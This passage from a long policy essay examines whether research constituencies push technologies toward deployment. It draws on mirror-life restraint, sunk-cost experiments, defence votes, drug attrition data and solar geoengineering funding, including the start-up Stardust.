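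In 2025 the field seemed almost united against creating mirror life. After a meeting in February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers declared that nobody should create it unless future research convincingly showed it to be safe. Two of the signers later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had halted. That October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities have said they will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for governments to agree on red lines well before anyone could cross them.

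The firmest rule so far is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. It bars federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous, including, according to a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. Another footnote acknowledges that stopping all such work, whoever funds it, would require new legislation. Federal funding for mirror life was already limited, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so the government was not giving up a large investment.

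Voluntary restraint may not hold. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, warns that some scientists may try to create mirror life anyway, because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk. It also reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a working mirror cell. This is hard to reconcile with the signers' belief in 2025 that all such work had stopped, though the study may be counting older statements. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a mirror organism is perhaps ten to thirty years away, so nobody has yet had to turn down a real opportunity to make one.

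### Timing, money and opposition

When a warning comes early, fewer people have a stake in the technology. In 2024 no company was selling anything that needed mirror bacteria, and no town depended on them for jobs. Chariot's biologists reported after the Atomic Energy Commission had chosen its site and design, and their own university had contracts to protect. LOHAFEX came after about twenty years of argument about fertilising the ocean with iron, but the companies pursuing it had already failed, so the result threatened few livelihoods.

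Early warnings rest on thinner evidence. The warning of 1992 came about as early as it could have, and it had no visible effect. Relman explains that the argument was then almost entirely theoretical. By 2024 chemists had made much larger mirror molecules, Adamala could list the remaining steps to a mirror cell, and the people giving the warning included some of those most likely to take those steps. Timing was also a problem in the dispute over the supersonic airliner's effect on ozone, because the best chemistry arrived after Congress had voted.

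Sponsors did fund research that produced unwelcome findings. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for the caribou research, and Indian and German public institutes paid for LOHAFEX. But the sponsors could not be relied on to act on the results or protect the people who reported them. In the terms of the earlier formula, the weak point was responsiveness for Chariot and detection for mirror life. The foundation's grant included money to assess the risks of mirror life, and there is no record of anyone suppressing a finding, but the enthusiasts had not asked an immunologist. That happened only after a funder looking for catastrophic risks paid someone to do it.

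The signers helped to found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that supports work on the danger and whose backers include Coefficient Giving. Its staff would have less to do if the danger turned out to be small. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not much of a reason to dismiss it, because many of the signers began as sceptics and several were giving up an ambition of their own. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that neither the institute nor its staff received money for their part in the research.

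Outside opposition was probably necessary only in Alaska. The commission had heard from its own biologists but carried on until villagers, conservationists and sympathetic scientists elsewhere made the project embarrassing. Campaigners and treaty bodies acted against iron fertilisation before LOHAFEX, the most discouraging experiment, because they feared dumping in the sea in general. They would presumably have opposed Planktos even if LOHAFEX had already succeeded. No protest movement preceded the reversal on mirror life. Scientists persuaded one another in private for two years and then briefed governments, but they were asking for restraint from a small field that still had plenty of other work to do.

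Historians can describe these cases because they are unusually well documented. Failures generally leave fewer records than successes. A chemist who abandons an idea after a bad toxicity test may never publish it, and a funder who turns down a second grant seldom explains why in public, so decisions to stop are almost certainly more common than the famous cases suggest.

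## Experiments and statistics on sunk costs, local interests and abandoned projects

Quantitative researchers have come closer than historians to measuring how strongly past commitments and local interests keep projects going. They have studied whether past spending changes people's decisions, whether defence work in a legislator's district makes that legislator more likely to vote for weapons, and how often companies drop products they have been researching.

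### Sunk costs in the laboratory

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the best-known experiments. Arkes and Blumer asked American college students to imagine running an airline that had invested $10 million in a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 per cent complete, another firm began selling a radar-proof plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 per cent of the money anyway. Another 60 students read that an employee had suggested spending the company's last $1 million of research funds on such a plane, when the same rival plane was already on sale. Only 10 agreed.

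The gap between 85 and 17 per cent probably overstates the effect of past spending. A company that is nine tenths of the way through can get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while the company in the other story gets only what $1 million buys. To address this, Arkes and Blumer ran the second story again with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. The two planes were now comparable, but these students had to spend ten times as much to get theirs. No version held constant both the money still to be spent and the plane it would buy.

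In another version, the students judged a fictitious Acme Airlines instead of "their" company. The share who would finish the plane fell to 37 of 58, or 64 per cent, while only 2 of 37 would start one. The two aircraft programmes that Washington cancelled ended when people who did not depend on them made the decision. The Acme result suggests that this detachment helps, but that detached reviewers may still dislike leaving a project unfinished.

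Students who had already "spent" the money also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher, at an average of 41 in 100, compared with 34 among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led students to spend more or whether they used it to justify spending more.

They also ran a test with real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre paid either the full $15 or a discounted $13 or $8, assigned at random. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used 4.11 tickets each on average, and the discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The effect of paying full price apparently wore off in about six months, but it may last longer in a research programme, which spends new money every year.

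Knowing the theory of sunk costs did not protect people from the effect. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, a $100 trip and a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the $100 trip, whether or not they had studied economics, and some had covered sunk costs in class that same term. More than half of an earlier group of students had chosen the $100 trip, so the effect varied a good deal even when the wording stayed the same.

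### Escalation and its replications

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw studied how personal responsibility affects such decisions. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) describes his experiment. Business students chose one of two research and development projects to fund, learned how it had turned out, and then divided a further sum between the two. Students whose choice had done badly gave it 64.8 per cent of the new money on average, while those whose choice had done well gave it 46.0 per cent. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. The effect was weaker among students who had not made the first choice.

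Staw's finding would be alarming if it were general, because a disqualifying result might then attract money to a project. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. When two researchers repeated the key condition with 96 people, the participants put 46 per cent of the money into the failing project. Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's materials but changed the subject to advertising or product design, and made seven comparisons with 365 students. Averaged over the seven comparisons, students reinvested 54 per cent after bad results and 55 per cent after good ones.

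Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among the 365 participants in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. Participants put more money into the more promising project. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study in which the researchers committed to a method in advance, reports partial support for Staw.

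The broader literature better supports the general idea of a sunk-cost effect. Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies in 2012 and found strong evidence that people persist more when they have already spent more money or time. Arkes and Blumer's explanation, that people hate to appear wasteful, has also held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three of Arkes's later studies of this explanation and reproduced the results of two. Past spending probably makes people somewhat more reluctant to stop. The evidence is much weaker for Staw's stronger result, that people invest more money after failure than after success.

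Most of these participants were students making imaginary decisions. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested a remedy in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. The remedy was to have someone other than the person who started a project decide whether to continue it.

### When continuing makes sense

Persisting with a project that is going badly can be the right choice. The management scholars Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf raised this objection in 1984, and Arkes and Blumer accept much of it, as do Armstrong and colleagues. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because the bus is probably closer than it was. Staw's students did not know what return either project would bring, so nobody can say that they chose wrongly. In one of Armstrong's experiments, 61 per cent of the students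 said they would have liked more information.

Continuing a struggling project can also preserve an option. Suppose one more test would cost $1 million and have a one in ten chance of revealing a product worth $15 million, and the company would otherwise give up. The test is worth $1.5 million on average, so the company should pay for it, even though the project will very probably fail. Stopping may destroy the option, because a dispersed team is hard to reassemble, as Boeing's was in 1971.

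Damage to reputation is another future loss that can look like a sunk cost. A government that abandons its partners may find fewer of them for its next project, and Britain worried about this when it considered leaving Concorde. A manager who admits failure may lose a promotion. In that case, continuing the project is rational for the manager but bad for the firm, a small-scale version of how a research constituency would behave. Teaching managers about sunk costs would not help, because they have not made an error in reasoning. The firm would have to change who decides whether to continue, or how it treats people who report bad news.

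Politicians also use past spending as an argument. In 1981 Senator Jeremiah Denton of Alabama said that ending the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, after spending $1.1 billion would be an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars. Arkes and Blumer point out that he may have had other reasons, but evidently thought this one would persuade people. They also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get plants under construction before opponents noticed. With a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us". But in 1984 an Indiana utility abandoned its half-built Marble Hill nuclear plant after spending about $2.5 billion.

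### Defence jobs and votes in Congress

Unlike the students in these experiments, legislators' voters often have jobs at stake. Political scientists have long suspected an "iron triangle" in which an agency wants a weapon, a contractor wants to build it, and a legislator wants the work done in their district or state. The Intercept (2021) described a case that closely fits this pattern. Representative Joe Courtney, who chaired the House subcommittee on sea power, voted for a $24 billion increase in military spending that included more than $560 million for an extra submarine. General Dynamics builds these submarines in his district, and its political action committee was his largest donor in the 2020 election.

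Such examples do not show that the work changed the vote. Courtney might have favoured submarines anyway, and voters in a shipbuilding district are likely to elect someone who does. Public Citizen's *Military-Industrial Complex Clinches Nearly 450,000% Return on Investment* (2022) has the same problem. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence, reports that the arms industry gave $10.2 million to members of the two armed services committees before they voted to add $37.5 billion and $45 billion to the Pentagon's budget. The percentage in the title makes sense only if the donations caused the increase.

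Researchers compare the recorded votes of members of Congress who have more defence work at home with the votes of those who have less. Thorpe explains in *The American Warfare State online appendices* how she coded such votes. In September 1993, for instance, the House considered an amendment to cut the ballistic missile defence programme by $1.5 billion. A vote for the cut scored 0 and a vote against it scored 1. The researcher then estimates how strongly local defence work predicts the score after accounting for party, ideology and other characteristics.

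The statistical results are weaker than the anecdotes suggest. In *The American Warfare State*, Thorpe notes that many case studies show legislators fighting for local weapons, but most quantitative research has had trouble finding the same influence in votes. Carlos Seiglie and Jun Xiang studied votes on military spending in the 2011–13 House, according to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative. They tested for the effects of a military base or arms manufacturer in the district and of donations from the industry, but party and the district's demographics accounted for the differences between members.

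Scholars have not agreed on how much contracts affect votes. The House rejected the 1993 missile cut by 272 to 160, so 57 members would have had to change sides for it to pass. If contracts had made each of 100 members ten percentage points more likely to oppose the cut, they would have added about ten votes against it. Ten votes would have decided the Senate's March 1971 vote on the supersonic airliner, but not the House vote on the missile cut.

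Legislators can also respond strongly to voters without any contractor being involved. Bartels, in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, estimated that strong public demand for defence spending in 1980 added almost $17 billion, or about 10 per cent, to the Pentagon's appropriation for 1982. However, people who live near defence plants may be keener on defence spending partly because they live there.

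Ideology is difficult to separate from local interest. Suppose that 80 per cent of conservative legislators and 35 per cent of liberal ones support a missile, whether or not their districts have contracts for it. If conservatives make up two thirds of the legislators with contracts in their districts and one third of those without, then 65 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second will support the missile. A researcher who did not control for ideology would wrongly attribute this 15-point difference to the contracts.

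Controlling for ideology removes this error but can introduce the opposite one. Researchers usually infer a member's ideology from past votes, and decades of shipbuilding may have made both the member and the voters more hawkish. If so, the control hides part of shipbuilding's effect on votes. *Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues* (2008), which covers major Senate votes from 1947 to 2000, finds that the influence of ideology changed enormously over the period. It also notes that earlier researchers had counted only the benefits of supplying the military, not a district's economic stake in the wider aims of foreign policy.

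Votes may also influence where contracts go. An agency can direct work to the constituencies of its supporters in Congress, a contractor can choose subcontractors in the districts of wavering members, and members can seek seats on the committees that matter to their states, as Idaho's Senator Dworshak did. A better study would compare the same members' votes before and after an event outside their control, such as a court-ordered redrawing of district boundaries, changed the amount of defence work in their constituencies.

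The evidence counts against a simple iron triangle in which contracts win majorities. A narrower version is still plausible, because final votes don't show much of what a well-placed legislator does. A subcommittee chairman can add funding for a submarine to a bill before anyone votes on it, and hundreds of members with no shipyard in their districts then vote for the whole bill. The triangle may therefore affect individual programmes, which need only a few patrons, more than it affects the size of the budget.

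### How often companies drop drugs

Drug development has the best statistics on abandoned research. Callies cited a figure of one compound in nine succeeding as evidence that research often leads nowhere. More recent success rates are lower. Chancellor (2024) analysed 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023 in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, with each programme testing one drug against one disease. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it in larger groups of patients.

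| Stage | Share that pass | Left from 100 starting Phase I | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 47.3 | 52.7 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 13.2 | 34.1 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 6.7 | 0.6 |

The overall rate of 6.7 per cent is down from 10.4 per cent in a similar analysis published in 2014. Chancellor attributes part of the fall to companies looking for evidence of effectiveness as early as Phase I and stopping weak drugs sooner. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reports that success rates across the industry have since held steady. The figures depend on the source, and *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) warns that databases curated by the industry may be unrepresentative.

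Of every hundred programmes, 93 fail, fewer than one of them at the regulator's review. Regulators have most of their influence earlier, because their rules make what the earlier formula calls responsiveness profitable. A company knows that it cannot sell a drug without convincing trial results, and a Phase III trial costs between $50 million and $250 million, according to Epistemic AI (2026), so it has good reason to abandon a weak drug before running one.

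*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 datasets on failed drugs from 1963 to 2016. On average, 77 per cent of failures were for biological reasons, mostly that the drug did not work well enough or was not safe, and about 23 per cent were for commercial, strategic or other reasons. Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing and want to show that it predicts human responses badly. In *Six decades of evidence*, a reply to a critic, the researchers said that the 77 per cent summarises the reasons companies reported, not the ultimate causes.

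Counts of individual trials look very different. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* classifies 28,561 trials that stopped early. Of these, 37 per cent stopped because too few patients had enrolled, 7.6 per cent because of negative results such as doubts about effectiveness, and 3.4 per cent because of safety or side effects. The two sets of figures are compatible, because a drug can fail in a trial that runs to its planned end, and that trial is not counted as stopped.

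Drug trials are now more often stopped for business reasons. Epistemic AI reports that its staff analysed 3,180 terminated Phase II and III trials and found that the termination rate rose from 11 to 22 per cent between 2013 and 2023. Mergers and changes of priority overtook lack of effectiveness as the leading cause, while safety concerns stayed about as frequent. Many abandoned drugs are therefore poor evidence of whether developers act on disqualifying findings, because dropping a drug that does not work, or that nobody will buy, requires much less restraint than dropping one that works but is dangerous.

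### Why drugs are a favourable case

Besides facing an outside regulator, drug companies have an unusual number of alternatives. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) reports that 22,940 drugs were in development at the start of 2026. Chemists whose compound fails can often move to another, whereas the scientists and engineers on a supersonic airliner had only one aircraft.

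Even here, some projects survive setbacks. Citeline's *Deal Terminations Not The End Of The Road For Licensed Drugs* reports that a drug has about an even chance of staying in development after its developer loses a partner. Around 14 per cent of the drugs from these broken alliances eventually won approval, so persistence was sometimes good judgement. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* reports that Biossil, a Toronto company, raised about $70 million to look for drugs worth reviving among those that had failed to complete clinical development.

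The success rate for individual candidates understates the chance that a research effort will get at least one to patients, because the effort can try many. If 20 candidates for the same disease each have a 6.7 per cent chance, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.933^20, or about 75 per cent. Similarly, a critic of geoengineering who fears that *some* method of cooling the planet will be used need not be reassured by the prospect that most individual methods will fail.

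Callies's figure therefore proves that research need not lead to use, but it does not show how a programme with no regulator and few alternatives would respond to a serious fault.

### What a direct test would need

None of these designs measures how a research constituency affects deployment. Sunk-cost experiments vary past spending, but the participants have no careers in the project and continuing it harms nobody. Voting studies measure support for budgets, mostly for weapons the armed forces already want, and local defence work is mostly production rather than research. Attrition rates show how often projects end, but not how much anyone stood to lose. A direct test would have to observe people's stake in the research, a disqualifying finding, and the decision that followed.

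Drug companies are a practical place to start. Researchers could collect trials with worrying safety results and ask independent experts, who did not know which company was involved, to grade how serious each result was. They could then compare how often companies with many other drugs and companies with none continued development. Small companies differ from large ones in other ways, so the most informative cases would be companies whose other drug had recently failed for unrelated reasons. That failure makes staff more dependent on the remaining drug without making the drug any better. If these companies continued more often than others after equally bad results, researchers could use the difference to estimate how much dependence on a drug makes a company less responsive to bad safety results.

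To measure the effect on deployment itself, a public funder could support many early technologies and randomly choose how to fund each one. Half would get a permanent institute with its own staff. The other half would get the same amount of money through fixed-term grants to scientists who had other work to return to. Outside experts would judge the hazards of every technology in the same way. Perhaps twenty years later, the researchers would record which technologies had come into use, and whether any had despite a disqualifying finding. Because both groups would have similar budgets, a difference in deployment would suggest an effect of the institutions and careers rather than of the knowledge gained.

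Such a trial would have to be large. If 10 per cent of the technologies with temporary grants came into use and 15 per cent of those with permanent institutes did, the funder would need about 680 technologies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That might be possible with pesticides or medical devices. No government will fund that many projects the size of a supersonic airliner, so for the largest technologies researchers will have to keep relying on histories and on programmes they can watch as they develop.

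## Observing a live case: solar geoengineering research

Solar geoengineering research can be observed while its outcome is still open, because no government has yet decided to use the technology. Historians usually study research programmes whose outcomes they already know. If the people who depend on geoengineering research are becoming a constituency for deployment, they should be starting to ask governments to use the technology, and officials should be starting to agree. Growth in the field alone would be weak evidence of this, since warming gives everyone more reason to be interested.

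The field has grown. More than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Joshua Elliott, whose programme at the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy organised the meeting, said the world had passed every reasonable threshold for its existing approach to climate change to work. He wanted more research because he despaired about emissions, not to justify money already spent. Heatmap describes the field as still deeply divided over funding, governance and deployment.

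### Where the money comes from

*Who Funds and Who Pays*, by Sanborn and Sapinski, traces payments for solar geoengineering between January 2020 and September 2025. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German organisation that opposes the technology, published the study in 2026. The foundation has supported critics of geoengineering since 2010, and in the preface it asks funders to stop.

Sanborn and Sapinski selected 746 articles mentioning both solar geoengineering and funding from a news database, added two earlier studies, and looked up the funders and recipients named in these sources. They identified 43 funders and 166 recipients. Known funding rose from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025, in constant 2024 dollars, and totalled about $128 million over the whole period.

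These are minimum figures. More than two thirds of the payments have no published value, and only two of the 24 philanthropic funders disclose what they give. Sanborn and Sapinski think the true total is at least three or four times higher.

Uneven disclosure also affects the trend. The Simons Foundation, an American charity, announced that it would spend $10 million a year for five years, but it does not publish the value of its grants, so the total excludes them. The total does include grants from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government launched in 2023 to fund ambitious and risky research. ARIA supplied more than $55 million of the 2025 figure, so most of the tenfold rise comes from one agency's new programme.

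Nearly nine tenths of the recipients are universities or government research bodies, and about two thirds of the research grants paid for computer modelling. There is therefore a research constituency. Most of its members are paid to simulate what aerosols would do, and like the LOHAFEX oceanographers, they can publish unfavourable results as easily as favourable ones.

Groups that campaign or inform the public are a more likely source of pressure for deployment, and they received about 95 per cent of their payments from private funders. Private funders made 69 per cent of their payments to research and 27 per cent to these awareness and advocacy groups, while public funders made 96.5 per cent of theirs to research. But Sanborn and Sapinski's category includes groups that promote outdoor experiments, groups that supply neutral information, and the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering,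 whose director is a prominent critic of the leading company. Funding for advocacy is therefore a poor measure of support for deployment.

More than half of the 33 foundations and investment funds in the study got their money from the technology industry. Sanborn and Sapinski suggest that these donors want to delay emissions cuts that would hurt businesses with growing electricity needs. They concede in a footnote that they cannot tell from their data what funders intend. Their search also missed the main organisations that campaign against geoengineering, including the Heinrich Böll Foundation itself, so it cannot be used to compare the two sides' resources.

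At least one donor to solar geoengineering research also has a commercial interest in deployment. Chris Sacca, founder of the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital, said in 2023 that humanity could not survive without reflecting sunlight. His firm has given money to SilverLining, a nonprofit that supports university research, and later led the largest investment in a company that hopes to sell deployment. The researchers who receive such money need not share his view.

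### A company that needs a customer

A company with investors has to sell something, unlike a university scientist. Stardust Solutions, a start-up led by former Israeli government physicists, has raised $75 million since 2023, according to *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026). It hopes governments will pay it to spread millions of tons of reflective particles in the stratosphere. Most of the money came from a single $60 million round in October 2025, about as much as Sanborn and Sapinski could find from all funders combined that year. Their data end a month earlier and so exclude this round.

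In a 2023 presentation for investors, Stardust projected "global full-scale deployment" as early as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. The company says this no longer reflects its thinking. But it is still seeking patents on its particles, and its investors can still make a profit only if a government buys the particles.

In January 2024 Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, approached Janos Pasztor, a former senior climate official at the United Nations. *The strange and totally real plot to blot out the sun* (Mathiesen and Hiar, 2025) reports that Yedvab wanted advice on building the public credibility that government contracts would require. A year later the company began lobbying Congress. *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) reports that Stardust's law firm, Holland & Knight, failed to disclose the work as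 the law requires and blamed a clerical error when reporters asked.

Pasztor advised Stardust to adopt "maximum transparency" and a code of conduct, and perhaps eventually to open its patents to everyone, as Volvo did with its seat belt. When Robinson Meyer interviewed the founders for Heatmap in October 2025, Stardust had published a set of principles but no code of conduct. Pasztor had left that summer because he felt he was becoming the company's spokesman.

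Yedvab argues that Stardust is giving governments a choice they may badly need. In DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026), he warns that governments could find they must cool the planet before anyone has finished the engineering. He says that governments will decide whether to deploy, and that Stardust will work only with those that have adequate regulation. This is a reasonable case for preparation, but it comes from a firm that will earn very little if the preparation shows that nobody should proceed.

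In May 2026 Stardust revealed that its particles are spheres of amorphous silica half a micron across, some with a core of calcium carbonate. It released six papers, most of them written with university scientists. Until then, outside scientists had to sign nondisclosure agreements to study the technology.

Michael Thompson, managing director of the Alliance for Just Deliberation, welcomed the publication but thought it looked more like a campaign than a contribution to science. Stardust's policy paper calls deployment premature. But Thompson (2026), in *Reading the Signals*, points out that the company also proposed a technical system for coordinating deployment between states. The system relies on the kind of particle Stardust could supply and on a particle-tagging method the company is trying to patent. He worried that the company was shaping the rules before anyone else could.

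The tagging matters because the stratosphere already contains so much sulphate that releases for an experiment would be hard to distinguish from the background. Amyad Spector, one of Stardust's founders, estimates that the smallest useful experiment with sulphates would need a million tons. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026), dated 3 December 2026, Kushnir, Spector and Matthew Waxman, a law professor who has advised the company on governance, argue that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require. If they are right, the particles would make some faults easier to detect. They would also make governments depend on the supplier for evidence about its own product, much as the Air Force once depended on Draper for advice about guidance.

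Stardust has already benefited from research on the harms of sulphates. Sulphates can cause asthma attacks and may damage the ozone layer, and Yedvab cites these faults as reasons to prefer his particle. A disqualifying finding about sulphates therefore might not end interest in the wider technology. That can be a sensible response, because a safer material would be an improvement, but each new material needs fresh testing.

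### What the academics say about it

University researchers have not broadly supported Stardust. In November 2025 the climate scientists David Keith and Daniele Visioni wrote that they were increasingly concerned about private companies trying to build and deploy solar geoengineering technology, and strongly disputed some companies' technical claims. Keith told DW that competition between firms works well for products that are easy to test, but that he was much more sceptical where "the whole issue is trust". He also doubted the safety claims, because a particle that is harmless in the stratosphere may become chemically active by the time it reaches the lower atmosphere.

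A theory of research constituencies would predict that someone in Keith's position would promote deployment. From 2007 he and another scientist directed a fund to which Bill Gates had given nearly $8 million by 2018, some of it for solar geoengineering. But Keith opposed the best-financed attempt to commercialise the field, which is evidence against the idea that its leading researchers will support any route to deployment.

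This evidence is weaker than it first appears, however, because academics also have their own work to protect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that specialists largely oppose Make Sunsets, a much smaller company, partly because they think it discredits more responsible research. Make Sunsets releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for $10 each. Specialists can denounce a reckless competitor and still want public money for their own programmes, or even favour deployment later under better management.

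Other objections concern who judges the evidence. Legal Planet's *Should private firms be involved in cooling the planet* (2025) compares geoengineering firms with drug companies, whose clinical trials governments regulate tightly because the companies have an enormous financial interest in good results. Shuchi Talati, the alliance's executive director, told Hiar that Stardust could not set its own safety standards and then certify that it had met them. No international treaty specifically governs research on stratospheric aerosols or their use.

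### Did the research prepare the way?

Opponents of geoengineering find the academics' surprise hard to take seriously. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, an initiative supported by almost 600 academics, wants governments to renounce the technology. Its paper *Solar geoengineering for profit* (2025) argues that such companies were to be expected when climate policy relies on markets and technology billionaires do so much to advance the research. The paper also raises the question of whose research the companies depend on. Make Sunsets cites prominent researchers on its website and calculates its credits using a rule from Keith's public statements, that one gram of aerosol offsets a ton of carbon dioxide. An opinion article in CleanTechnica (2026) goes further and calls it folly to develop a technology that only enables deployment for profit.

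Stardust's founders partly confirmed the influence of published research when they told Meyer that two documents had changed their thinking. One was a 2021 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, which recommended a federal research programme but said it must remain a minor part of climate science. The other was a 1997 newspaper article by Edward Teller, who had also promoted clean bombs and the Alaskan harbour. Teller claimed that blocking one per cent of sunlight would cost between $100 million and $1 billion a year, far less than cutting emissions.

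The critics are right that scientists cannot control who uses their results. But Stardust's history supports only one of the routes from research to use that philosophers have proposed, the one in which outsiders use published knowledge. Its founders came from Israel's nuclear research centre and other government work, not from the community that studies geoengineering, and no institute created the company to ensure its own survival.

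It is also unclear how much a ban on research would have prevented. Teller's article came long before the recent growth in funding, and he could cite the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which had cooled the world by about half a degree. A determined company might have started from the article and the eruption alone. The National Academies' report probably made the idea more respectable to investors, since it discussed solar geoengineering as something people might develop fairly soon, but nobody knows whether they would have invested without it.

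Stardust has since become a constituency itself. It has about 25 employees, investors who expect a return, and lobbyists, so it meets the first half of the test, which requires a group with a stake in deployment to be approaching officials. There is no sign yet of the second half. No government has agreed to buy anything, and the most likely customers have barely begun to form a view. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) introduces a set of studies of states and industries and describes their interests as unsettled but changing quickly.

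American politics shows how open the question is. *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reported that in July 2026 a former adviser to President Trump suggested Republicans embrace the research, partly because it might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline. Such an alliance could matter more than anything researchers do, as the Nazi government's interest mattered to IG Farben. But less than two weeks later, *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) described an organised effort to turn the party against the research through lawsuits, donations and social media.

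### An uphill struggle?

Some researchers think moving from research to deployment is an uphill struggle, not a slippery slope. *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?* (2018) describes a one-day workshop in London where Rob Bellamy and Peter Healey of Oxford asked 16 experts to imagine the next twenty years of research. The experts came from government, industry, campaigning and universities. Most were British, with a few from Brazil, Germany and India.

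The experts worked in four groups, each of which drew timelines for two techniques. Two of the four techniques remove carbon dioxide from the air, so only half of the exercise dealt with reflecting sunlight. Both groups that considered stratospheric aerosols expected researchers to keep working mainly on modelling and governance for some years, and thought any deployment would provoke a formal moratorium. One of these groups doubted that anybody would ever use aerosols, and the other thought more research would increase uncertainty instead of knowledge.

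Bellamy and Healey concluded from obstacles like these that geoengineering research faced an uphill struggle and that governments should find responsible ways to encourage it. They also wanted developers to keep their systems flexible in case the slippery slope proved real.

The expectations of sixteen people are weak evidence about the future, even if the people are well chosen. The workshop was meant to explore possible paths, and "uphill struggle" is the researchers' interpretation of what the groups drew. A hard start also does not rule out later momentum, since the established products that held back Elmer Sperry's inventions had once been new themselves.

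The forecasts have had mixed success. Funding was the only way the groups could think of for governments to encourage research on reflecting sunlight, and ARIA has since funded it. In the aerosol scenarios, Bellamy and Healey mention China, a desperate island state and coalitions of governments as possible users, but no company backed by venture capital. Expectations about emissions have also worsened. The United Nations now acknowledges that limiting warming to 1.5 °C is out of reach, which makes an emergency measure easier to argue for.

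One group predicted that brightening clouds at sea would feed "chemtrail" theories, the belief that aircraft are secretly spraying chemicals on the population. Such beliefs now influence politics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues against state and federal bans on research into climate intervention. Mexico banned solar geoengineering experiments after Make Sunsets launched balloons there. African environment ministers have called on governments not to use the technology, but the UN Environment Assembly has adopted neither of the two resolutions on the subject put before it.

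### Cancelled experiments

Researchers have struggled to carry out even small outdoor experiments. Since 2008, they have completed only two outdoor tests that released small amounts of aerosol to study stratospheric injection, one in Russia and one in Britain, according to DW. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that a proposed test might release about a kilogram, far less than an aircraft emits on one flight.

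In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to spray a little water from a tethered balloon. The test posed almost no physical risk, but critics saw a rush to build equipment for a technology that nobody had decided to use. Public discussion also revealed that one of the investigators had a patent interest in the balloon system. The investigators themselves cancelled the test.

Harvard's SCoPEx project took longer and cost more before it failed. Its scientists wanted to release particles above northern Sweden and study how they behaved. In early 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous organisations in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected that the project had not consulted them. Harvard's advisory committee recommended more public engagement, the team suspended the flight, and the university ended the project in March 2024. Opposition also halted a cloud-brightening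 test in Alameda, California.

These cases are good evidence against the idea that research leads irresistibly to deployment. SCoPEx had respected scientists and a university behind it, yet after roughly a decade it had not released anything. But the cases do not show that bad results stop geoengineering, because opponents prevented the researchers from obtaining any results. Thompson points out that SCoPEx and Alameda failed over consent and process, not science.

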